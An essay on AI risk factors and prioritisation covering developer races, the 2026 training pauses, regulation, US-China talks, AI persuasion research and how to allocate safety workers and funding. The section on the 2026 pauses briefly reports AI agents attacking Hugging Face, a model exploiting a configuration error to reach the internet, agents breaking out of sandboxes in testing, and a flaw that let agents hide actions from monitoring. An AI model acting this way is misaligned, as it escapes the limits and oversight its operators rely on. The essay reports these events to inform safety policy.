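Most people in this debate accept that some background conditions make an AI catastrophe more likely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list competition between developers, corporate indifference and coordination failures among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. People disagree about how large these effects are and whether anyone can reduce them. Someone who thinks nothing can slow the race between developers will prefer technical research that helps even if the race continues.

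### Why competing developers cut safety work

In an invented example, two companies are building similar AI models. The first to release one earns $100 billion, and the other earns nothing. Only the first model released could cause a disaster. The chance is 2% if its developer tested it fully and 4% if the developer cut the tests short. If both companies make the same choice about testing, each has an even chance of being first. If only one cuts its tests short, it is certain to be first.

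| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | Expects $50 billion, with a 2% chance of disaster | Expects nothing, with a 4% chance of disaster |
| Company cuts tests | Expects $100 billion, with a 4% chance of disaster | Expects $50 billion, with a 4% chance of disaster |

If the rival tests fully, cutting tests brings the company an extra $50 billion and adds two percentage points of risk. This is profitable unless a disaster would cost the company more than $2.5 trillion. If the rival has already cut its tests, doing the same still brings in an extra $50 billion but adds no risk. Both companies therefore cut their tests, although they would earn as much, with half the risk, if neither did. A fine of more than $50 billion would remove the incentive. An agreement would too, if each company could check that the other was keeping it.

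A race may also favour the least careful developer. McAleese points out that anyone who wants safe superintelligent AI has to work out both how to build it and how to align it, while a reckless developer only has to work out how to build it.

Competition can also make companies more careful, since customers may avoid a model that leaks their data. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies would compete on safety, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But he also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

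Anthropic's safety policy is some of the clearest evidence of this competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). In July, senior employees at several leading developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

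The people who made these statements know the pressure at first hand, but they also have an interest in blaming their rivals. Neither the policy nor the letter shows how much competition adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Estimating that would require knowing which safety work developers had skipped and what it would have prevented.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Developers have slowed down several times since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the later slowdowns were larger than the first ones. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

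| When | What happened | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares models for release for two weeks | Other work continued |
| August 2026 | Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Other work continued |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
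| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |

OpenAI's September pause in frontier AI training provides some evidence that extra time makes AI safer. The pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

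A company also has selfish reasons to stop and repair its security after an embarrassing failure. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. He announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when investors might have preferred faster growth. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

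The delay shows that Anthropic could still slow down voluntarily after the February policy change, but not that a company would do so while falling behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as the company currently winning the race, so it could delay more easily than most.

Six weeks is also a short time. Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn so much from existing models. If a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, as McAleese roughly guessed in 2022, six weeks would lower it by about 0.1 points. Researchers may now achieve more in a year than he assumed, but the reduction would be smaller if a rival used those weeks to catch up and then took fewer precautions.

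### Can agreements or laws slow the race?

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises three steps Amodei proposed in September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek wider agreements, including with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to slow down.

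The evaluators would make the other steps easier, because a company that can check its rivals has less reason to fear that they are cheating. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. However, sharing safety methods is easier than agreeing to slow down, because a company can share a testing method without giving up its lead.

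Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own. In the example of the two companies, the plaintiffs would allow each to test fully but forbid the agreement that makes full testing practical. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that Amodei had written that some coordination would need a legal waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

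A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem. Amodei set out principles for such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next. If each pause delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would take about four generations of models to gain a year.

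On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The pace of development would then depend on evidence of safety instead of a fixed number of days, but governments would need a reliable way to measure both the systems' intelligence and the strength of the safeguards.

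David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that these companies could absorb the costs but businesses making small, specialised models could not. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Legislators could meet part of Sacks's objection by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Karpf agrees that the race is harmful and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he does not think the industry should police itself.

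Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws. The White House and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord in September, and on 3 December they set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. These steps could expose careless work, but none of the announced deadlines limits how fast a company may advance its AI.

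Individual companies have restrained themselves for weeks at a time, but nobody has yet shown that a group of rivals can do so for a year. The events of 2026 make it harder to claim that competition rules out any restraint, but they give little support to a plan that needs a long slowdown, especially one that relies on promises companies can revise, as Anthropic revised its own in February.

### War between great powers

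A war between great powers could raise AI risk by making governments less careful. They might put AI in charge of weapons before testing it properly, tell developers to skip safety checks, or stop warning the other side about dangerous systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his warning that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

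Estimates of the size of this effect are mostly guesswork. Ord put great-power war's contribution to existential risk at about 1.7 percentage points. In a 2023 profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare put the chance of such a war within roughly 30 years at about one in three.

Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how dangerous such a war would have to be:

extra existential risk if war occurs = 1.7 points ÷ ⅓ ≈ 5 points

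If Clare's one in three were the chance of war for the whole century, a war would have to add about five percentage points to existential risk for Ord's estimate to be right. If the chance were one in ten, it would have to add about 17. These figures assume that all the harm comes from war itself, but Ord also counted the effects of tension between countries that never fight, so a war would actually have to add less. Still, even five points is a lot to attribute to an event that most people would probably survive.

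History gives only limited evidence of how likely the war is. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. Evidence about how war would affect AI is weaker still. The atomic bomb shows that countries at war can build dangerous technology quickly, but Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start, escalate or prolong a war.

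In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to AI.

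US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings while the countries continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

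An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and officials in Beijing had to judge whether the US government had ordered the attack. The agreement on military decisions is harder to evaluate. A commander who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not understand any of them. Without written terms, neither government can tell whether the other has broken the agreement.

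The United States and China are still racing to develop AI while they discuss rules for it. Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Trump said both leaders wanted AI rules for safety. In the same week, he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. The talks show that rival governments can cooperate on narrow risks, so work on testing standards or incident reports could realistically be adopted. They seem much less likely to agree soon on limits to AI development.

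### AI persuasion and public reasoning

Damaged public reasoning could raise AI risk if it led voters, officials or company directors to ignore good warnings or believe bad ones. For example, a company might use thousands of AI accounts to persuade people that a proposed safety law would eliminate their jobs. A legislator who needed their votes might oppose the law, even if it would eliminate very few jobs.

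AI systems can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because people in a study can easily say they have changed their minds, but giving away money costs them something.

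An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

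These experiments support the first part of the argument by showing that AI can change what people think or do after a conversation. For AI persuasion to lead to worse decisions about AI, people would also have to listen to the system outside a study, and the effect would have to last and survive opposing messages. The change in opinion would then have to push someone with power over AI towards a worse decision.

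In an invented example, a conversation changes study participants' support for a safety law by ten percentage points. Outside the study, only 5% of voters have such a conversation. Half of the effect fades before they vote, and the other side's AI cancels half of what remains.

change in overall support = 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 points

A change this small could decide a very close vote but would usually make no difference. If half of all voters regularly relied on one persuasive AI system, the change would be ten times as large. The danger therefore depends at least as much on who controls popular AI systems, and for what purpose, as on how persuasive those systems are.

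AI persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI system weakened belief by about 20% on average among people who believed a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted for at least two months. Because AI persuasion can last, the finding also adds to the concern about manipulation.

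Public opinion may also have less influence on AI decisions than the argument assumes. Concern about AI was widespread in late 2026, but Congress had not passed the laws that even the leading developers wanted. A more useful study would give groups of officials the same practice decision about AI safety, expose some groups to persuasive AI systems arguing for each side, and measure whether those groups made more mistakes than the others. Without evidence like this, rules on AI persuasion are easier to justify as protection against fraud and manipulation than as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

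### When nobody knows which direction is safer

Changing a condition can make matters worse. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a likely risk factor, and it could plausibly make countries more hostile and less willing to pay for safety. But it could also reduce spending on AI, which would slow development and give researchers more time. The effect of growth may also reverse as a country gets richer. Growth could make a poor country more stable, while further growth in a rich one could mainly pay for larger AI models.

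Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) presents an economic model in which growth can raise risk for a time and lower it later, because richer societies choose to spend more on safety. Stagnation can therefore prolong the dangerous period. The invented figures below show how the total risk depends on both the yearly risk and the number of dangerous years.

| Economy | Risk each year | Years of danger | Total risk |
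|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 0.3% | 40 | 11.3% |
| Stagnant, slightly lower yearly risk | 0.2% | 100 | 18.1% |
| Stagnant, much lower yearly risk | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |

Nobody can measure these yearly risks, so a general campaign to raise or lower economic growth would be a poor way to reduce AI risk. People have stronger reasons to want growth, such as better health and less poverty.

Slowing AI has a similar problem. Besides the other risks that build up during a delay, McAleese mentions a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before developers make full use of it. If companies stopped training models for a year but kept building data centres, their models could improve suddenly when training resumed. A pause that also limited new data centres would reduce this danger but would be harder to agree on.

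A measure can also reduce one risk factor while making another worse. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. This might make a slowdown acceptable in Washington but harder to negotiate with Beijing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on the September proposals, quotes Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which described the proposals as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Sacks's objection raises a different conflict, since expensive safety rules could leave a few companies with even more power.

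Direct safety work can have harmful side effects too. Making models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more profitable, which may attract money to the AI race. Anthropic is a larger, disputed example. Its founders wanted to show that a careful company could succeed, and it has since supported stricter rules and embedded evaluators, but its success has also pressured rivals to move faster. Judging its overall effect would require knowing how those rivals would have behaved without it.

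Warnings about AI carry a smaller risk of the same kind. They can build support for safety laws, but they could also convince a government that AI is too powerful to let a rival build first, or convince a frightened person that violence is justified.

A project's expected value is much lower when it's unclear whether the project will lower risk or raise it. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. The expected reduction is only 0.2 points, a fifth of what the project would achieve if it were certain to help. This is a reason to prefer projects that are unlikely to backfire, such as incident reporting or better tests for dangerous abilities, and to try riskier ones on a small scale first. It isn't a reason to do nothing, because nobody can fully predict the consequences of leaving an AI race alone either.

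### Long plans and shared weak points

Work on risk factors often depends on a long series of events. Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the risk from developer races by designing a way to inspect data centres. In this invented plan, each step has a 50% chance of succeeding if the previous ones have succeeded:

1. The inspection method works.
2. Governments include it in an agreement.
3. Developers keep to the agreement.
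4. The extra time leads to safer AI.

The whole plan has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 chance of working, or about 6%. Someone who looked at each step separately might think the plan reasonable, since no single step is unlikely to work. To be as valuable as a project that was certain to work, the plan would have to reduce risk 16 times as much when it succeeded.

Supporters of work on risk factors can reply that direct research also depends on several steps succeeding. A new method for detecting deception in AI systems has to work on small models, then on much more capable ones, and developers have to use it even if it delays a release. If each of those three steps has a 50% chance, the project has a 12.5% chance of success, twice that of the inspection plan. Whether developers use the method also depends on competition, so work to reduce competitive pressure can make technical research more likely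 to matter.

Multiplying the chances of each step can make a plan look worse than it is if later steps become easier after earlier ones succeed. Governments that have already signed an agreement want it to work and may help to enforce it. If the chances of the four steps were 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the plan would have a 25% chance of success. A plan can also partly succeed, for example if developers use the inspection method voluntarily after governments fail to agree.

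Campaigners have a better chance if they pursue several plans at once, such as a national law, an agreement between companies, a treaty and insurance rules. If each plan has the same 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. The last column assumes that they all need the same fourth step, which is that extra time leads to safer AI.

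| Number of plans | Chance that at least one works if they are independent | Chance if they share the fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 48% | 37% |

If the plans share a fourth step, the chance of success can never exceed 50%, however many plans people add. Nearly all plans to slow AI share that step, because they assume developers will use the extra time well. OpenAI used its September pause to find and fix real security flaws, which is encouraging. But aligning much more capable systems may be harder, and a few more weeks might make little difference.

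## What one more person or dollar achieves

How much a newcomer achieves depends partly on how many people already do the work. Two people who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and on how much a race between developers adds to the danger, can therefore still disagree about where the next volunteer should go. An engineer who joins a safety team of 200 may take a job that somebody almost as good would have filled. If only two lawyers have studied AI-enabled coups, a third might draft the first rule against them, or might find that nobody yet knows what such a rule should require.

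### How many people work on each issue

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control. The figure comes from a September 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time staff. That count is the sum of staff estimates for more than 100 organisations that work on AI safety.

The count is only a rough measure of how many people work on loss of control. Almost half of the people counted work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks, and some of them are at Forethought, which also studies coups and space. But the count leaves out university researchers who do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation. It is also out of date, because its figure of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic comes from well before the company began moving many more employees into safety and security in late 2026.

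The figures for smaller fields are impressions rather than counts. 80,000 Hours says that only tens of people focus directly on AI-enabled power concentration, and only a handful on how to treat digital minds. For AI risks in general, it has estimated that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges, but it also gives a looser figure of fewer than 10,000. The two estimates probably differ mainly in what they count as working on AI risk.

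Safety staff at the leading companies may be a small part of the total. In March, Olson (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*) roughly estimated that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Money is easier to count, but the amounts are changing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Earlier in 2026, its chief executive had warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. An estimate of how neglected AI safety is can therefore become badly wrong within months.

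The letter also reports that funding for technical safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If both documents use the same categories, about $194 million of the 2025 total went to security and field-building.

Pandemic prevention can look more than 1,000 times as well funded under the widest definition as under the narrowest. 80,000 Hours reports that the world spent around $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks, but most of that would not help against a new engineered virus. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity specialist, gave less weight to less relevant spending and estimated $1–10 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks less than $100 million goes to the approaches that seem most effective against the worst pandemics.

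| Issue | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | About 1,000 people (2025) | Almost half do non-technical work, some of it on other risks |
| Power concentration | Tens of people | An impression, with no count behind it |
| Digital minds | A handful of people | An impression, with no count behind it |
| Engineered pandemics | $1–10 billion a year | Depends on how much general health spending is relevant |
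| Risk factors, such as developer races | Some of the 500 non-technical staff | The count doesn't divide staff by the risk they work on |
| Meta-level work | Part of the $351 million from Coefficient Giving (2025) | The total also covers technical safety and security |

### Why the next person may do more in a smaller field

Suppose that progress on a problem gets harder in proportion to the number of people already working on it. Going from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000, and the next person's value is:

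value of the next person = scale × solvability ÷ number of people

The comparison below uses headcounts close to those from 80,000 Hours. The other figures are invented.

| | Loss of control | Power concentration | Power concentration, if a quarter as solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Solvability | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| People | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the next person | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

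Loss of control is ten times as large a problem as power concentration, but if the two are equally solvable, the next person does twice as much good on power concentration. If power concentration is half as solvable, the next person does equal good on either. If it is a quarter as solvable, they do twice as much good on loss of control.

The advantage of a small field also shrinks as people act on it. If the problems are equally solvable and 50 newcomers join power concentration, the field has 100 people and the next person would do just as much good on loss of control. The first of the 50 does twice as much good as they would have done on loss of control, but the last does hardly any more. For the whole group:

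total added = scale × solvability × ln(people afterwards ÷ people before)

As a group, the 50 newcomers add 0.69 units by working on power concentration. They would have added 0.49 on loss of control, so they do about 40% more good, not twice as much. 80,000 Hours accepts that its list would have to be completely different if everyone followed its advice.

The formula gives absurd answers for the smallest fields. If work on digital minds had a scale of 1 and five people in it, the next person would add 20 times as much value there as on loss of control. If the field were empty, the first person would add infinite value. In reality, the first few people may achieve little because they have no colleagues to correct them and no officials who want their advice.

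Headcounts also leave out people who reduce a risk without meaning to. If judges, journalists and election officials contribute as much as another 50 specialists would, power concentration effectively has 100 people working on it and loses its advantage in the example.

### Why solvability is the least certain input

Errors in the headcounts affect the estimate of how much good one more person does. If "tens" means 20 people, the next person does five times as much good on power concentration as on loss of control, but only 1.1 times as much if it means 90. Someone could narrow that range in a few weeks by contacting the organisations involved.

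Scale is harder to estimate because AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. The ten-to-one ratio in the example could easily be three to one or fifty to one. But people can at least ask many experts the same question and see how their answers change.

Solvability is the least certain because there has never been an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup, so nobody can check what doubling the effort to prevent one would achieve. One more safety researcher would help most if the problem is difficult but solvable. They would add little if current methods can't prevent loss of control, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or if companies will solve the problem as a normal part of building their systems, as 80,000 Hours says some people expect.

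In work on power concentration, it can be unclear whether a project would help or harm. A law that gives a government strict control over military AI may stop a company from seizing power, but make it easier for the government to abuse its own. A project like this can have negative solvability, meaning that more work on it makes the problem worse. In that case, the small number of people working on it is not a reason to join them.

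### When money grows faster than the number of people

An extra dollar and an extra person are not interchangeable. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. If $1 billion were shared among the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count, each would get more than $900,000. The real amount per person is lower because the field has grown and some grants cover two or three years, but the funding is still large for such a small workforce.

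A simple invented model shows why this matters:

research output = √(people × money)

If money triples and the number of people stays the same, an extra person becomes about 1.7 times as valuable and an extra dollar about 0.6 times. This is because the work requires both people and money, so the scarcer one becomes more valuable. The effect would be weaker if the money attracted new people or paid for AI systems that could do people's work.

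This favours taking a job in AI safety over earning money to donate to it, at least for people whose skills are hard to find. It is less reliable as a guide for smaller fields. A researcher with a good plan for studying digital minds may be unable to get a salary, even while funders of technical safety struggle to find enough people.

### How 80,000 Hours makes its list

As of March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed the world's most pressing problems in this order:

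1. AI systems that seek power, which is the charity's name for loss of control
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. A group of emerging AI issues: digital minds, gradual disempowerment, AI tools for better decisions, space governance and catastrophic new weapons
5. Great-power conflict
6. Factory farming
7. Wild animal suffering
8. Global health
9. Climate change

The top three are the same as in the copy that Small Wars Journal (2026) published in January. One of the emerging issues, AI tools for better decisions, resembles the meta-level work that the charity removed in 2025. These tools would help people deal with the other problems, much as improving institutions would.

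The list once had numerical scores. Arden, who was the charity's website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the charity dropped them because the calculations behind them had not really shaped the staff's views, and because they made the ranking look more precise than it was.

A commenter described the old scores as logarithms, so that adding them was equivalent to multiplying scale, neglectedness and solvability. If one point stood for a factor of ten, scoring a problem just one point too high on all three criteria would make it look 1,000 times as pressing as it was.

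When Arden wrote, the charity had two research staff. It surveyed its employees and outside advisers, discussed their rankings and used the previous list as a starting point. Arden then decided on the order, without a formal vote. This process may have changed since. It lets the staff consider things that a formula leaves out, but a reader who disagrees with one assumption can't recalculate the result. For example, someone who thinks power concentration is half as solvable as the charity does can't tell whether it should drop to third place or to tenth.

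80,000 Hours also says it draws on research and advice from organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Forethought. If all three agree that an issue deserves more attention, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had investigated the issue independently.

### What the MIT survey measured

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. This process, called the Delphi method, helps people correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous.

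MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel that included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from large companies. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario, with 95% confidence intervals.

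| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
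| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The five averages are so close that their order means very little. The list also mixes direct risks with risk factors, so the probabilities for competition and dangerous capabilities partly describe the same disasters. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

A "catastrophe" in the survey can also be much less severe than an existential catastrophe, since more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses is enough to qualify. COVID-19 far exceeded both thresholds, with 80,000 Hours putting its toll at more than 20 million deaths and its cost at over $10 trillion. The survey's 18% for power centralisation is therefore not the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

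Average severity can also understate the worst risks. Suppose risk A is certain to kill 100,000 people, which counts as severe (level 4) in the survey. Risk B has a 50% chance of doing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing ten million. A's average severity is 4 and B's is 3, but B is expected to kill 50 times as many people. This may be one reason false information is in the top five and AI misalignment is not, even though the experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%.

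Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Specialists in a risk also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The results can't be used to rank the treatment of digital minds, because the severity scale didn't include harm to AI systems and experts interpreted the question differently.

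### Why severity does not show where to help

Even a perfect survey of severity would not show a volunteer how many people already work on each risk. Saeri and colleagues also say they did not ask how tractable each risk is.

The difference between the two scenarios does not show how much one more researcher would add, because it reflects everything that governments and companies could do together, including passing laws. It is also an imperfect measure of solvability. Precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points and from power centralisation by seven, but larger risks have more room to fall, and the experts may have been thinking of precautions that were already under way.

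The survey's results can be misleading in the worked comparison because its power centralisation category includes economic inequality as well as the seizure of political power. Part of the 18% chance of catastrophe that experts gave this category therefore comes from harms that work on coups wouldn't prevent. The experts gave misalignment almost the same chance, but treating the two problems as equal in scale on that basis would imply that the next person would do 20 times as much good on power concentration as on misalignment.

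The survey is more useful to a government deciding how to divide its whole risk budget. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, which advises organisations to address each risk in proportion to its expected harm. Governments need to know how large each risk is, even if thousands of people already work on it.

### How Coefficient Giving sets its priorities

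Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns. If an extra dollar does more good in one area than in another, the funder moves money there until the returns are about the same. The same reasoning applies to the comparison of headcounts.

The rule works less well if the best project doesn't exist yet. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants were possible only because its staff first recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. A funder that only compared the applications it received would have missed these grants. Now that its budgets are larger, Coefficient Giving wants its staff to spend less time comparing small differences between grants and more time working out what a whole problem needs.

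Coefficient Giving has chosen to spread its AI funding across work that seems useful in many different futures. It has also set up a team to plan for the possibility that AI transforms society within the next few years. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand alignment research. Coefficient Giving has also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in 2026, up from $65 million in 2025.

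These sums are a poor guide to which problem matters most. Coefficient Giving is on track to spend over six times as much on AI safety as it had committed to biosecurity when it published its figures, but the amounts depend on how many good projects each field has and how quickly staff can assess them, as well as on how important the funder thinks each problem is. The funder says its main constraint is staff time. A small field may therefore receive little money because nobody at a foundation has had time to look for projects in it.

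### What changes for one person

Someone choosing a job should multiply the value of the next person by how well the work suits them. In the worked comparison, an average newcomer adds 0.02 units on power concentration and 0.01 on loss of control. An engineer who is average on power concentration but three times as effective as the average newcomer on loss of control would add 0.03 units there, which reverses the choice. 80,000 Hours thinks that a better fit could make as much as a hundredfold difference, though differences that large may be rare.

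People can often apply their skills to a new problem without changing careers completely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a great economist, who would probably do better to apply economics to an important problem than to become a biologist. Someone who isn't sure can try the work on a small scale first, for example by spending a month on a short paper about AI and constitutional law and asking two specialists to criticise it.

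Small fields can also take in only so many people at once, as MacAskill warned when he urged more people to enter them. If 25 newcomers each needed a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, supervising them would take 0.5% of the field's time in a field of 1,000 people, but 10% in a field of 50. The newcomers might be worth it, but the field would have less time for research until they could work alone.

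The first people to enter a field can also help others decide whether to follow. Suppose 50 newcomers plan to work on loss of control, and power concentration is equally likely to be just as solvable or only a quarter as solvable. One researcher spends a year finding out which is true. If the problems are equally solvable, all 50 switch and add about 0.2 units more than they would have on loss of control. The expected gain is half that, 0.1 units, which is ten times what one more person would add on loss of control.

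This invented researcher gets a clear answer within a year, and 50 people act on it. Real pioneers may learn only that one approach failed. Their work is more useful if they publish what they tried, including the failures, so that the next person doesn't have to repeat it.

### What changes for a funder

A person usually has one career at a time, but a funder can support many projects at once. If each doubling of effort has the same effect, the best division of people or money between two problems is:

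a problem's share = its scale × solvability ÷ total scale × solvability for both problems

In the worked comparison, power concentration would get 95 of the 1,050 people (about 9%) if it were as solvable as loss of control, and 26 (about 2.4%) if it were only a quarter as solvable. In the second case, the field would have more people than it needed, but it should still exist.

A funder who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely would aim to have about 6%, or 62 people, working on power concentration. Since 50 people already do, the funder could pay for another dozen and wait to see what they learn. This is a better response to uncertainty than moving hundreds of people at once or putting everything into the problem that seems slightly more promising.

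Early grants can be small compared with what they lead to. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student side project that later grew into the MATS fellowship. The fellowship's first round had only five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. But a funder tends to pick its successes when it describes its history. To judge whether early grants are worthwhile, a donor would need to know how many similar projects received money and failed.

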